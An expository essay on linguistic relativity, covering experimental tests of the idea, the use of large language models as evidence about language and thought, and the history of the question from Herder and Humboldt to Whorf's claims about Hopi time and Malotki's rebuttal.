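# Do large language models reflect the structure of the mind? Linguistic relativity and the history of the question

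## The question and the terms it needs

Russian has two basic colour words, *goluboy* for light blue and *siniy* for dark blue, where English has only "blue". A Russian speaker describing the colour of a blue car has to pick one of them. An English speaker can say "light blue" but doesn't have to specify the shade. Scholars have argued for more than two centuries over whether differences like this lead speakers of different languages to see or think about things differently.

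Linguistic relativity is the claim that differences between languages produce differences in how their speakers habitually think or perceive. It is popularly called the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, although neither man formally stated such a hypothesis, according to the reference article *Whorfian hypothesis*. Its main rival is universalism, the view that human concepts, or the basic structure of language, are the same everywhere and languages differ only superficially. Researchers now also bring large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into the debate because these models learn mostly from text.

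### Four claims about language and thought

People who argue about language and thought may be defending any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The most modest view is that language expresses thoughts already formed. On this view, languages are "merely windows into the mind" (Barner, Li and Snedeker, 2010). One reason to believe this is that people mean much more than they say. Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), in *Relations between language and thought*, give the example of restaurant staff who say that the ham sandwich wants his check; everyone understands that a customer wants to pay. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic relativity*, repeat two arguments from the psychologist Steven Pinker. First, "Kids make nutritious snacks" has two readings, so someone who notices both must distinguish them in some form other than the sentence itself. Second, if people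 thought only in words, nobody could coin a word for a new idea. These are good arguments that thought is something other than silent speech, but they leave open whether speech influences thought.

Linguistic relativity claims that language influences thought, but the claim is hard to state without making it trivial. Khalidi (2023), in *Language-Thought Processes*, takes up a challenge from the psychologists Paul Bloom and Frank Keil that language influences thought every time one person tells another something, so a claim worth testing has to say more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* gives a usable form with two parts, either of which could be false while the other is true. The linguistic part is that a feature F is obligatory in one language and optional in another. The psychological part is that habitually speaking the language with obligatory F has some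 specified relation to a cognitive effect C. For the Russian blues, F is the forced choice between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue), and C might be greater speed in telling light blue from dark.

One plausible way language could affect thought is by making some things easier to remember. Earl Hunt and Franca Agnoli, whose work Khalidi discusses, gave the example of Californian surfers who call waves "hollow" or "flat". They suggested that storing a single word for a kind of wave in long-term memory saves space in short-term memory, which is scarcer. People without the word can notice and remember the same waves, but with more effort.

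Linguistic determinism is the much stronger claim that a person's language fixes what that person can think, so that some thoughts are unavailable to speakers of some languages. The example of the blues is evidence against it, since English speakers easily grasp the distinction once someone points it out. Wolff and Holmes describe a more systematic result from Barbara Malt and colleagues, who showed pictures of common storage containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups differed significantly in which containers they called by the same name, but they made comparable judgements of which containers were similar. If names fixed concepts, the similarity judgements should have followed the names. The result is also evidence against relativity for containers, but it provides little evidence about colour or space, where the answer could be different.

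The remaining claim, here called the enabling claim, is that having any language at all makes new kinds of thought possible. Majid, in *Language and Cognition*, credits the anthropologist John Lucy with separating this claim from the question of what difference it makes to speak one language rather than another. The best evidence for the enabling claim comes from deaf people who grew up with neither a spoken nor a sign language and invented simple gesture systems of their own. According to Majid, studies of such people, and of communities where a new sign language is emerging, suggest that language plays a critical role in reasoning about spatial relations, number and other people's minds.

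The enabling claim can be true where relativity is false. An example is Spelke's account of number in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017), in which exact number concepts depend on language but do not vary between languages. Newborns who heard sequences of 4 syllables looked longer at pictures of 4 objects than of 12, and those who heard 12 did the reverse. Newborns also distinguish 6 from 18 but not 4 from 8, so their sense of quantity is approximate and limited by ratio. Monkeys have this sense too, but it cannot represent exactly seven. Spelke proposes that children get exact numbers by combining it with an equally ancient ability to represent objects as members of kinds, and that learning nouns, number words and the grammar of noun phrases lets them combine the two. Children everywhere learn a language without instruction, so they all arrive at the same numbers.

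Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues trained Russian–English bilinguals on addition problems in one of the two languages. Afterwards, the bilinguals were faster at exact sums in the language they had trained in, but the language made no difference when they estimated. Wolff and Holmes observe that this is an effect of language on cognition but not linguistic relativity, because exact calculation went no better in Russian than in English.

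The Pirahã of Brazilian Amazonia complicate the case. They have no words for exact quantities. When Peter Gordon asked them to lay out as many batteries as there were nuts in a row, they put out more batteries for more nuts but rarely the right number. If the missing words explain the errors, then languages differ in whether they give speakers the means to represent exact quantities, and linguistic relativity holds for number after all. Spelke notes that other researchers dispute the reports about the Pirahã.

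The enabling claim also has opponents. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that language and thought are separable in the brain. Some of its evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other brain damage. The New York Times (2024) reported that people with aphasia can still do algebra and play chess. But most of these patients spoke normally before the damage, so their abilities show that an adult can reason without working language but leave open whether a child could acquire the concepts without it.

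### From a difference in words to a difference in thought

The two Russian words are evidence only of how Russians talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Linguistic Relativity Hypothesis*, much of the older case for relativity consisted of pointing to a difference between two languages and asserting that it amounted to a difference in thought, which assumes what is in dispute. The containers show why this is a mistake, since the words for them differed greatly but people's judgements of them did not.

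A non-linguistic test is therefore valuable. It tests thought or perception with a task that requires no words, such as matching coloured squares or remembering where an object stood. It helps if the task has a correct answer, because people asked which of two pictures is "more like" a third may otherwise use the names to decide.

English verbs tend to convey the manner of a movement (jog, roll) and Greek verbs its path (enter, ascend). Anna Papafragou and colleagues tracked the eyes of English and Greek speakers who watched short animations. When the viewers knew they would have to describe what happened, the Greek speakers were much more likely than the English speakers to look at the path. When they simply watched, the two groups looked at largely the same things. If the researchers had tested only viewers who had to describe the animations, they could have concluded that the two groups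 perceived movement differently, when the viewers were preparing to speak, which the psychologist Dan Slobin calls "thinking for speaking."

At the very end of the animations, however, the groups did diverge, even when they were only watching. Wolff and Holmes think the viewers were spontaneously putting the scene into words to remember it, even though the instructions hadn't asked them to describe it.

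In verbal interference, the experimenter keeps a participant's inner speech busy during the task, for instance by having the person repeat a syllable or rehearse digits. If a difference between two groups of speakers then disappears, it depended on using words at that moment, as happened with the Russian speakers' advantage in telling the two blues apart. If the difference remains, language may have had a more lasting effect, or something other than language may be responsible.

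Any second task is a distraction, so verbal interference experiments need a control task that distracts without being verbal. Lupyan (2009) used a visual and spatial one. Verbal interference made healthy adults worse at grouping things along a perceptual dimension, but not at grouping them by theme, meaning by what goes together in life. People with aphasia show much the same pattern. The visual and spatial task did not produce it, which is fair evidence that words were helping with the sorting itself.

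Neither method removes the problem that speakers of different languages usually also differ in schooling and culture. Training studies avoid this problem. Majid cites one, which she co-authored, in which brief practice with a new linguistic structure changed people's performance on a non-linguistic task. Because the experimenters assigned the practice, language was the cause, at least for an effect of that size in the laboratory.

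### What a large language model is

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process. The network contains a very large number of adjustable weights. Given "To be or not to", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares that output with the token that really came next and nudges the weights so that the right token would have had a higher probability. The usual measure of error is

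$$-\log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

which is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Engineers repeat this over text that can run to trillions of words. For a chatbot they then train the model further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its replies, so a chatbot's output reflects those choices as well as the original text.

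Each token first becomes an embedding, a list of numbers. Tokens that writers use in similar ways end up with similar lists. The lists then pass through layers, the network's successive processing steps, and each layer revises every list using the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" comes to contain information about "class". Similarly, the word "blue" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about paint as in one about sadness, but has different numbers after the later layers.

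Two lists from the same model are easy to compare. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lists from different systems are harder to compare, because the seventeenth number in one model corresponds to nothing in particular in another model, let alone in a person. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the pattern of similarities among the same items in each system. For example, people might rate the similarity of cup and mug 9 out of 10, cup and spoon 4, and mug and spoon 3, while a model's cosines for those pairs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The scales differ, but the pairs fall in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Researchers use many more items than this, and a hundred words give 4,950 pairs.

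A high correlation means that two systems arrange the same items in much the same way, but it doesn't show that either system uses that arrangement. Millière and Buckner point out that structural correspondences are everywhere, and that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system's success depends on it. Researchers can test this in a model by changing its internal states. When they erased information about singular and plural from one model's internal states, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

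### Three ways to use a model as evidence

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt ask separately whether large language models are good models of a collection of texts, of language learning, and of language itself. A dispute about thought needs a slightly different division, between the language model as an instrument, as a learner, and as a possible thinker.

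Used as an instrument, a language model measures patterns in what people write. Ladyman and Nefdt compare models to thermometers, which became precise and reliable well before anyone could say with confidence what they measured. Similarly, researchers can use a model to find out how differently Russian writers use *goluboy* and *siniy* without settling whether the model understands either word. But the results don't show how those writers think. They describe vocabulary in much finer detail, so the old objection to drawing conclusions about thought from vocabulary still fully applies. The measurements also inherit the biases of the text, and further training on human preferences can shift the results.

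A model used as a learner shows what it is possible to learn from text. A single success refutes the claim that something can't be learned this way. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Others then found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and that when they altered that activity to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on a patchwork of local rules instead of one coherent procedure, but it still learned the information about the board from the transcripts. If a model can similarly learn from words alone how colours resemble one another, then ordinary talk contains that information, and people could in principle learn it from talk too.

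Whether people do the same is a separate question. Language models take in orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) objects that work of this kind usually treats a network as a proxy for a theory of the human mind that nobody has spelled out. It also lists points of grammar on which models and people differ.

Small models trained on about as much language as a child receives narrow the gap. They also let researchers do something no one could do with children, which is to change one thing in the input and see what the learner no longer acquires. A model's failure to learn something is weaker evidence than a success, because a different network might have learned it.

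In the boldest use, researchers treat the model as a possible thinker in its own right and ask whether language shapes its thinking. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), for example, explores whether internal differences between languages explain a model's uneven performance across them. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question in two languages, without the differences in upbringing that complicate comparisons between people. But English dominates the training text of most models, so a worse answer in another language may reflect a shortage of text rather than the language's structure.

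Whether a model thinks depends partly on the definition of thinking. Millière and Buckner report that the best models match or surpass people on many complex reasoning problems, but that philosophers may still decline to call this reasoning if they require a reasoner to hold beliefs and to take some of them as grounds for others. The question is also hard to test, because a model that receives only text gets every task in words. The non-linguistic test therefore has no direct counterpart, and researchers have to look at internal representations instead.

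Infants have a rich stock of concepts before they learn a language, and a text-trained model does not. A finding that the language of the input shaped what the model does would therefore be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence about people. The opposite finding would be more interesting. If a model trained only on text came to represent things in much the same way whatever the language, then differences between languages need not produce differences in concepts, even when there is nothing but language to learn from. Relativity might still be true of people, but it would not be inevitable.

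## Herder, Humboldt and Boas on language and worldview

For most of the history of Western philosophy, the usual view was the most modest of the four claims, that language expresses thoughts people already have. Aristotle gave this view its classic form. The historian of linguistics James McElvenny, in *Our language, our world*, describes it as the assumption that words are mere labels people apply to existing ideas to share them. Aristotle took the ideas to be the same for everyone, so a Greek and a Persian would have the same idea of a horse, and a Greek who learned Persian would gain new labels but no new ideas.

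If everyone's thoughts are alike, the grammars that express them ought to be alike underneath. Antoine Arnauld and Claude Lancelot, two scholars connected with the abbey of Port-Royal near Paris, published a general grammar based on this principle in 1660. They analysed the sentence "Invisible God created the visible world" as three judgements, that God is invisible, that God created the world, and that the world is visible. One language might express all three in a single clause and another might use separate clauses, but the judgements would be the same. Grammarians were still trying to base grammar on logic in the nineteenth century. McElvenny (2016), in *The fate of form in the Humboldtian tradition*, names the German Karl Ferdinand Becker as a late example.

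Missionaries in the Americas had meanwhile struggled to translate Christian doctrine into Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and Otomi, another language of Mexico. In *Podcast episode 4* (2020), an interview on the website History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences, the Humboldt scholar Jürgen Trabant argues that such experiences helped convince Europeans that different languages create different thoughts. Trabant calls this a "catastrophic insight" for British philosophers such as Francis Bacon and John Locke, because it meant that everyday speech had already shaped the ideas they wanted to examine. But the missionaries' difficulty is weak evidence that languages create different thoughts, because someone who has never heard of the Trinity lacks the idea as well as the word. An English speaker in the same position would need just as long an explanation.

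Enlightenment writers discussed these differences as the "genius" of a language, from the French *le génie de la langue*. They meant its distinctive character, which they often took to reflect the mentality of the nation that spoke it. But they used the term so loosely that one of them complained it was hard to say what it meant. The term also did not explain how a language came to have such a character.

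### Herder's account of the first words

In his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (1772), the German philosopher and poet Johann Gottfried Herder rejected the theory that God had given people language. He argued that people would already have needed reason, and therefore language, to understand God's teaching. He also rejected the theory that language grew out of cries of pain and pleasure. Animals cry out too, and he thought crying alone could never lead to naming things.

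According to Herder, humans also have reflection (*Besonnenheit*), which McElvenny explains as the ability to recognise and think about one's own thoughts. Herder imagined a person meeting a sheep. To the eye it is one shape among many, and to the hand it is a confusing mixture of sensations. Then it bleats, and the sound stands out from everything else. The person uses the sound as a mark to recognise the animal: "Now I will know you again. You bleat!" Herder considered this mark a word already, even if the person never says it aloud, and the person can later use it to tell someone else about the sheep. Many things make no sound, but Herder thought the senses were connected closely enough for a sound to suggest a sight. The German word *Blitz* (lightning), for instance, conveys in sound something of the suddenness of the flash.

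Herder argued that because things have many properties, different peoples would have picked out different ones, and their words would preserve these different perspectives. He gave many examples from travellers and scholars. Arabic reportedly had 50 words for the lion and more than 1,000 for the sword, while the Caribs had only four words for colours. In his account, the differences grow over time. Children learn their parents' words along with the feelings and associations their parents attach to them. One group comes to prefer a word that another stops using, meanings shift, and eventually separate national languages form.

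This is a good explanation of how vocabularies come to differ, but much of it is about how people's lives shape their language. People who live among camels, for example, need words for camels. It is less clear that these words then affect how later speakers think, and Herder himself gave reasons for doubt. He warned scholars against assuming that people still have an old metaphor in mind once the word has become ordinary. He also reported that the Peruvians had no words for time, space or justice, yet often reasoned in accordance with these concepts, which he thought they had not yet made distinct to themselves.

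### Humboldt's "formative organ of thought"

Wilhelm von Humboldt (1767–1835), a Prussian diplomat and the founder of the University of Berlin, knew far more languages than Herder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt*, he did fieldwork on Basque and, while envoy in Rome, copied a former missionary's large collection of Native American grammars. His best-known work on language appeared in 1836, after his death, as the introduction to a study of Kawi, a literary language of Java.

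In *On Language*, Humboldt calls language "the formative organ of thought". He argues that mental activity is fleeting, so to form a concept, a person has to separate something from the flow and hold it still. A spoken word makes this possible because it leaves the speaker's mouth and returns through the ear, which lets the speaker examine their own thought as an object. Humboldt believed that the same process occurs in silent thinking, and that nobody could form concepts without language.

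So far this is a version of the enabling claim. To account for differences between peoples, Humboldt argued that a word copies the image an object leaves in someone's mind, not the object itself. Sanskrit, for example, has one name for the elephant that means "two-toothed" and another that means "having a hand". Humboldt thought that the words of a language also resemble one another in consistent ways, so that every language contains "a characteristic world-view". His claim depends on this overall pattern, because a single language can present the same thing in more than one way, as the elephant's names do.

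Humboldt thought people could partly move beyond the worldview of their first language, though he sometimes sounded like a determinist. He wrote that each language draws a circle around its speakers, who can leave it only by stepping into the circle of another language. He thought learning a foreign language gives a person a new standpoint, but an incomplete one, because the learner brings the old worldview along.

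Language and its speakers also influence each other. No two people mean exactly the same thing by a word, and Humboldt compared the small difference to a ripple that spreads through the whole language. Each generation inherits a language that guides its thinking, then changes that language slightly by using it. A language has far more power over an individual than the individual has over it, but Humboldt insisted on leaving room for freedom. He also thought humans had so much in common that one could equally say the species has a single language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is therefore misleading to identify his philosophy with either Whorf's relativity or Chomsky's universal grammar.

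Humboldt was cautious about vocabulary too. Missionaries had recorded words for highly abstract concepts in languages of the Philippines and the Americas. He called it "most precarious" to judge from a dictionary what concepts a people has, because they may express an idea with a longer phrase or with a metaphor that outsiders don't recognise. This is one reason to distrust lists of missing words, as well as Herder's remarks about the Peruvians.

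### Form, and an example from Nahuatl

Humboldt looked for a language's worldview in its form, meaning whatever is constant in how its speakers turn thought into sound. Later scholars distinguished a language's outer form, such as its sounds and endings, from its inner form, its underlying organisation. McElvenny notes that Humboldt used the term "inner form" only fleetingly.

Humboldt did not think that a grammar book could capture the form of a language. He said that language is an activity, not a product, and that it exists only in connected speech. Grammar and dictionary are "hardly even comparable to its dead skeleton". To learn a language's character, a scholar has to study how its best speakers and writers use it. Humboldt compared the form of a language to a face, which people recognise at once although no measurement of its parts explains why. He admitted that each face seems different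 to everyone who looks at it, which is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to describe a worldview in a way others could check.

He nevertheless compared grammars in detail, asking among other things how the words of a sentence show their relation to each other. In Sanskrit, noun endings show much of this. *Aśvaḥ* is a horse as the subject of a sentence, and *aśvam* is a horse as the object. The root expresses the concept and the ending its role, and the two form one word. Classical Chinese has no such endings, and a reader often has to recognise the verb by its meaning.

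Nahuatl gathers the information in the verb. In *ninacaqua*, "I eat meat", *ni* means "I", *naca* is "meat" and *qua* is "eat", so the verb contains its object. When the noun stays outside the verb, a small marker in the verb refers to it, as in *nicqua in nacatl*, roughly "I eat it, the meat". In a passage that McElvenny translates, Humboldt compares such markers to peaks that show where to look for the other parts of the sentence.

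Humboldt preferred the Sanskrit method because it marks the relation while keeping each concept intact, whereas Nahuatl merges one concept into another. He still ranked Nahuatl above Chinese on this point because Nahuatl treats the sentence as a unit and marks the relations within it. His description of the three kinds of grammar is useful, and linguists still call the Nahuatl pattern incorporation. But his ranking also assumes that people whose language marks a relation more clearly grasp that relation more clearly, and he gave no evidence about speakers to support this. A Chinese reader who understands that somebody is eating meat knows who is eating what as well as a Sanskrit reader does.

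### Inner form and the ranking of peoples

Humboldt thought it obvious that more gifted nations would have better languages, but he did not rank languages simply by how civilised their speakers were. He considered Inca Peru the most civilised country in the Americas but ranked its main language below Nahuatl, and he ranked Burmese below Delaware, a North American language.

H. Steinthal (1823–1899), the most prominent of the scholars who took up inner form, drew a sharper line between languages that had it and languages that lacked it. With Moritz Lazarus, he developed *Völkerpsychologie*, the "psychology of peoples", which aimed to describe the mentality shared by each nation. Inner form was supposed to reveal that mentality. Steinthal asked whether a language has elements that purely express relations, as the English word "behind" does. Some languages use an ordinary noun instead, saying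 "A back B" for "A behind B". Steinthal called these languages "formless" and held that their speakers represented the relation as if it were one more thing. He claimed that the languages of the Americas had no inner form at all, however complex their grammar.

But prepositions often begin as nouns. English "beside" comes from "by the side", though speakers can use it without thinking of sides. Steinthal replied to this kind of objection that the Indo-European languages had always had a separate class of formal roots. The linguist August Friedrich Pott saw no historical basis for this claim and also accused Steinthal of bias. Thai and Burmese build words in much the same way as Chinese, yet Steinthal counted only Chinese among the languages with true form. Pott suspected that Steinthal was unwilling to call the language of a great civilisation formless.

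Georg von der Gabelentz (1840–1893), a specialist in Chinese, argued that a noun can become a preposition in a single generation. Parents may speak of the "belly" of a house as a metaphor, while their children understand the word to mean "inside". The American linguist William Dwight Whitney had likewise argued that languages differ in form only by degree. Gabelentz also suggested that much of grammar, such as gender and agreement, is a luxury that exists because people enjoy shaping their speech beyond what communication requires, and that habit then turns their choices into rules. If he is right, a grammatical rule may reflect the taste of earlier speakers and be poor evidence of how people think today.

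Gabelentz proposed a new field, typology, which would survey the grammatical features of the world's languages and find out which tend to occur together. Its "highest task" would still be to explain those tendencies by the mentality of nations. Few linguists took up the proposal at the time.

Most nineteenth-century linguists had turned to the history of languages, where they could get firmer results. A historical linguist can observe that Latin *c* before *a* usually became *ch* in French, so that *cantare* (to sing) gave *chanter* and *campus* (field) gave *champ*, and can then look for exceptions. Linguists had no comparable way to check claims about Humboldt's inner form. According to McElvenny, they saw the connection between language and thought as at best a task for the future, and at worst as idle metaphysics. They also concentrated on the Indo-European family and neglected much of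 Humboldt's factual work. Franz Bopp, a leading figure among them, kept claiming that the languages of the South Pacific were decayed Sanskrit even after Humboldt had shown that they form a family of their own.

Leo Weisgerber revived the idea of inner form in Germany in the 1920s. In *Das Problem der inneren Sprachform und seine Bedeutung für die deutsche Sprache* (1926), he counted everything that people think in the forms of a language as part of that language. He later argued that each language community has its own perception of the world.

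### Boas on missing words

In the United States, anthropologists took up the question, and many of them ranked peoples by their supposed stage of mental evolution, with Europeans at the top. To them, a language without abstract nouns or words for high numbers seemed to confirm that its speakers could not think abstractly or count.

Franz Boas (1858–1942), who had trained in Germany, accepted part of the evidence but rejected the conclusion. According to McElvenny, Boas agreed that many American languages lacked abstract terms and indefinitely large numbers. He thought this was because their speakers had never needed to talk about such things, not because they lacked the capacity, and that the languages would soon adapt if the need arose.

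Boas took this outlook largely from Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), his mentor in Berlin. Bastian taught the "psychic unity of mankind", meaning that all humans have the same basic mental faculties. He held that each people's "ethnic thoughts" are different arrangements of the same "elementary thoughts". Much earlier, Herder had made a similar point about numbers, that peoples with few number words had as many as they needed. Boas went further and used the point to argue against the whole ranking.

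In the *Handbook of American Indian Languages*, whose first volume appeared in 1911, Boas wanted each grammar to follow the language's own inner form, as though an intelligent speaker had worked out the categories by analysing his own speech. He aimed to describe how these languages differed from Sanskrit and Latin, whereas earlier scholars had judged them by how closely they resembled those two.

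The reply is a strong argument against linguistic determinism if people do acquire the missing concepts when they need them. It is not an objection to linguistic relativity, since two peoples could have the same mental capacities and use them differently because of their languages. Boas's student Edward Sapir, who had written a master's thesis on Herder's treatise, and Sapir's student Benjamin Lee Whorf could therefore reject the ranking of peoples and still argue that language influences thought.

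### Why Humboldt's claim could not be tested

Humboldt believed that a people's mind and language were so closely fused that anyone who knew one completely could derive the other. To test this, a scholar would have to describe a people's mind from some other source, predict the language, and compare the prediction with the actual language. Humboldt admitted that the earliest nations left no other source, because "we know the nations, as such, only by their languages". He therefore recommended looking for a nation's mentality in the structure of its language. But he also held that languages differ because the mentalities of nations differ, so his only evidence for this explanation was the language he was trying to explain.

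A non-linguistic test would break this circle, but Humboldt had none, and his theory made one hard to imagine. If nobody can form a concept without words, then any task that requires concepts also requires words, even when the person doing it is silent. Modern versions of relativity avoid the problem by making weaker claims. An experimenter can time how quickly Russian speakers distinguish two shades of blue without first settling whether all thought requires language.

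Humboldt discussed one natural experiment, the case of children who move to a foreign community before they can talk. They grow up speaking its language, which suggests that a language owes little to the inherited character of a nation. He accepted that this happens but replied that hardly anyone had observed such children closely enough to know how hard they had to work to overcome their "native pattern", or whether it survived in the finest nuances of their speech. He did not say what evidence would show that they had no native pattern.

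## Whorf's claim about Hopi and time

According to Darnell and Irvine's *Edward Sapir*, Sapir (1884–1939) was the only professionally trained linguist among Boas's students. He recorded thirty-nine Native American languages, and in *Language* (1921) he used some of them to argue that language and culture have no necessary connection. The Hupa, Yurok and Karok of north-western California attended one another's religious ceremonies and lived so much alike that he found it hard to tell which tribe had contributed what to their shared culture. Yet their languages belonged to three different families. The Athabaskan languages are closely related, but their speakers ranged from hunters in Alaska to the Navajo of the Southwest.

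Eight years later, Sapir's emphasis was very different. In *The Status of Linguistics as a Science* (1929), he wrote that people are "very much at the mercy" of their society's language, and that "the worlds in which different societies live are distinct worlds". He suggested that people shown a dozen lines of different shapes see them as straight, crooked, curved or zigzag because those words suggest the groups. But in the same paper he called the patterning of language largely "self-contained", meaning that the rest of a culture has little effect on it.

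These statements are compatible if a language's grammar develops by its own rules, whatever its speakers' way of life, but still affects how they think. The Californian tribes are a problem for this reading, though, because Sapir had described them as united in "action, feeling, and thought". If speakers of three unrelated languages think alike, their languages can't have put them in distinct worlds.

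*The immediate sources of the 'Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis'* connects Sapir's change of emphasis with his favourable review of *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), by C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards. The book was one of many from the period about how words mislead people. As McElvenny explains, propaganda had spread through radio and film, and many writers wanted to free the public from the power of language. Sapir thought linguists could help. In 1924 he wrote that he knew "no better way to kill spurious 'entities'" than to study very different languages. In 1929 he added that philosophers need to understand language if only to protect themselves from their own habits of speech.

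### The "empty" drums

Benjamin Lee Whorf (1897–1941) was a fire-prevention engineer for an insurance company in Hartford, Connecticut, and had come across misleading words in that work. He kept the job while he studied with Sapir at Yale in the 1930s.

In *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, Whorf (1941) drew on the hundreds of fire reports he had analysed. He wrote that people took great care around full petrol drums but smoked near "empty" ones, which may be more dangerous because they contain explosive vapour. He blamed the ambiguity of "empty", which can mean either that a container no longer holds its usual contents or that it is "null" or "inert". People called the drums empty in the first sense and then behaved as though they were empty in the second.

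Whorf gave several other examples. A factory insulated its equipment with a material the workers called "spun limestone", and nobody kept flames away from it. Acid fumes had turned part of it into a substance that releases flammable acetone when heated, and the insulation burned vigorously. Whorf thought the ending "-stone" made it sound fireproof. At a tannery, a workman threw a match into what looked like a pool of water. Rotting waste in the basin was giving off gas, which caught fire.

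A word could plausibly have encouraged a bad inference in some cases, but Whorf had no comparison group of workers who called the same drums something else. Vapour is hard to see, so a worker with no word for "empty" might also have lit a cigarette. In the tannery case, Whorf reported only what people would ordinarily call the basin, not what the workman had called it. Even if he was right about every fire, the examples show the effect of choosing one English description over another and don't compare English with other languages.

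### What Whorf said Hopi lacks

Whorf suspected that grammar had a similar but much larger influence, and he thought the best way to see it was to study a language very unlike his own. He chose Hopi, spoken in north-eastern Arizona, and learned about it mainly from one speaker living in New York. He compared it with "Standard Average European", his name for English, French, German and neighbouring languages, which he grouped together because they hardly differed on the points that interested him.

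One of those points was how the two languages count days. English speakers say "ten days" just as they say "ten men", although ten men can stand together on a street corner and nobody experiences ten days at once. Whorf argued that the shared grammar leads English speakers to picture time as a line of identical units, "like a row of bottles". In Hopi, he wrote, plurals and the numbers one, two, three apply only to things that can form a group. Hopi speakers count days as first, second, third, so "they stayed ten days" becomes "they stayed until the eleventh day".

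Nouns supposedly reinforce the picture. An English speaker who asks for "a glass of water" names a container and a shapeless substance inside it. "A moment of time" follows the same pattern, as if time were a substance that fills moments. Whorf said that Hopi speakers ask for "a water", and that their words for summer and morning are a kind of adverb rather than nouns, meaning roughly "when it is morning". In his account, they cannot say that summer is hot, because summer is only the condition of its being hot.

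He also denied that Hopi verbs have tenses. He said their forms show whether the speaker is reporting an event, expecting one or stating a general truth, and that a report can be about the present or the past. Finally, he said that Hopi speakers almost never use words for space to talk about time, whereas English speakers do when they call a meeting "long".

Whorf made his most sweeping statement in *An American Indian Model of the Universe* (Whorf, 1950), an essay he drafted in about 1936 that was published after his death. He wrote that Hopi "contains no reference to time, either explicit or implicit". Where Europeans divide time into past, present and future, he thought the Hopi distinguish the "manifested" from the "manifesting". The manifested is everything the senses can reach or have reached, whether past or present. The manifesting includes the future and everything mental, such as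 wishes and plans.

Whorf's evidence included the Hopi verb *tunatya*, "to hope". In the form that marks the start of an action, it means "comes true", not "begins to hope" as an English speaker might expect. Whorf thought this was because the Hopi regard hoping as an activity that helps bring an event about, so the hoping ends when the event begins.

### From grammar to habitual thought

Whorf (1940), in *Science and Linguistics*, turned these observations into a general principle. "We dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages," he wrote. He called his conclusion a new principle of relativity, which holds that people who observe the same physical evidence will not form the same picture of the universe unless their languages are similar or can somehow be "calibrated". He also imagined a physics based on Hopi, with no variable for time or velocity, in which every object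 and event would have an "intensity" instead.

In the 1941 essay, Whorf tried to connect grammar with behaviour. He argued that people who imagine time as a ribbon marked off in equal blank spaces will want to fill them in, and so Europeans developed diaries, accounts, calendars and hourly wages. Hopi speakers, he said, count each day as the return of the same thing, which he compared to repeated visits from one man. How a host treats a visitor today can affect that man's next visit, whereas working on one man does not change other men.

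He saw this attitude in the importance the Hopi attach to preparation. An official called the Crier Chief announces events well in advance. People pray and direct good thoughts towards the crops. In ceremonies for rain, dancers repeat one short step thousands of times. Whorf thought this made sense to people who believe that repetition builds up an effect.

Whorf was more careful than his reputation suggests. He saw "connections but not correlations" between language and culture, and said that nobody could infer the existence of Crier Chiefs from the lack of tenses in Hopi. He also thought that people perceive space in much the same way whatever language they speak.

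Whorf believed that language is more rigid than culture, because a whole grammar changes more slowly than customs do. But his essay also contains a simpler explanation of Hopi behaviour. The Hopi farmed poor soil with little rain, and their crops failed without preparation, persistence and cooperation. Farmers in that position would probably value preparation whatever their grammar was like. Whorf said these conditions and the language had shaped each other, but he gave no way to tell how much the language had contributed.

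### Malotki's reply and the defence of Whorf

After Whorf's death, popular writers reduced his account to the claim that the Hopi have no concept of time. The German linguist Helmut Gipper went to the Hopi reservation to check what Whorf had written. In *Is There a Linguistic Relativity Principle?* (1979), he reported that Hopi does have nouns for periods of time, that these nouns can be the subject of a sentence, and that some have plurals. He also pointed out that some of Whorf's own material contradicted the claim that Hopi never refers to time.

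Gipper's student Ekkehart Malotki learned Hopi and spent several years on the reservation. This work led to *Hopi Time* (Malotki, 1983), a book of more than 600 pages with chapters on units of time, the sun, the stars and the ceremonial calendar. The table compares some of the Hopi expressions that Gipper and Malotki recorded with Whorf's claims.

| Whorf's claim | Hopi expressions |
|---|---|
| No words refer to time | *yas*, "last year"; *uyis*, "at planting time"; *tapki*, "it got to be early evening" |
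| Periods of time have no plural, and speakers don't count them as they count objects | *löyöm múyawt*, "two months"; *payom múmúyawt*, "three months" |
| Speakers don't use words for space to talk about time | *ep*, which means both "there" and "then" |

The months are a direct counterexample. The speaker who gave them to Gipper used ordinary numbers, and the doubled syllable in *múmúyawt* marks the plural.

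Casad (1985), in a review titled *Hopi Time*, reports that the book also describes how the Hopi kept track of time. They used a knotted string and a notched stick as calendars. They timed the stages of the farming year by the points on the horizon where the sun rose and set, and some walls had holes that lined up with the sun's rays at certain times. These practices are better evidence about thought than the vocabulary is, because they are things people did. The notches on a calendar stick look very much like the row of identical units that Whorf considered foreign to Hopi thinking.

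The linguist Bernard Comrie called Malotki's case "devastating" in a review quoted on the web page *Hopi Time*. Comrie also complained that Whorf had presented his ideas without a single Hopi sentence, so readers could not check them.

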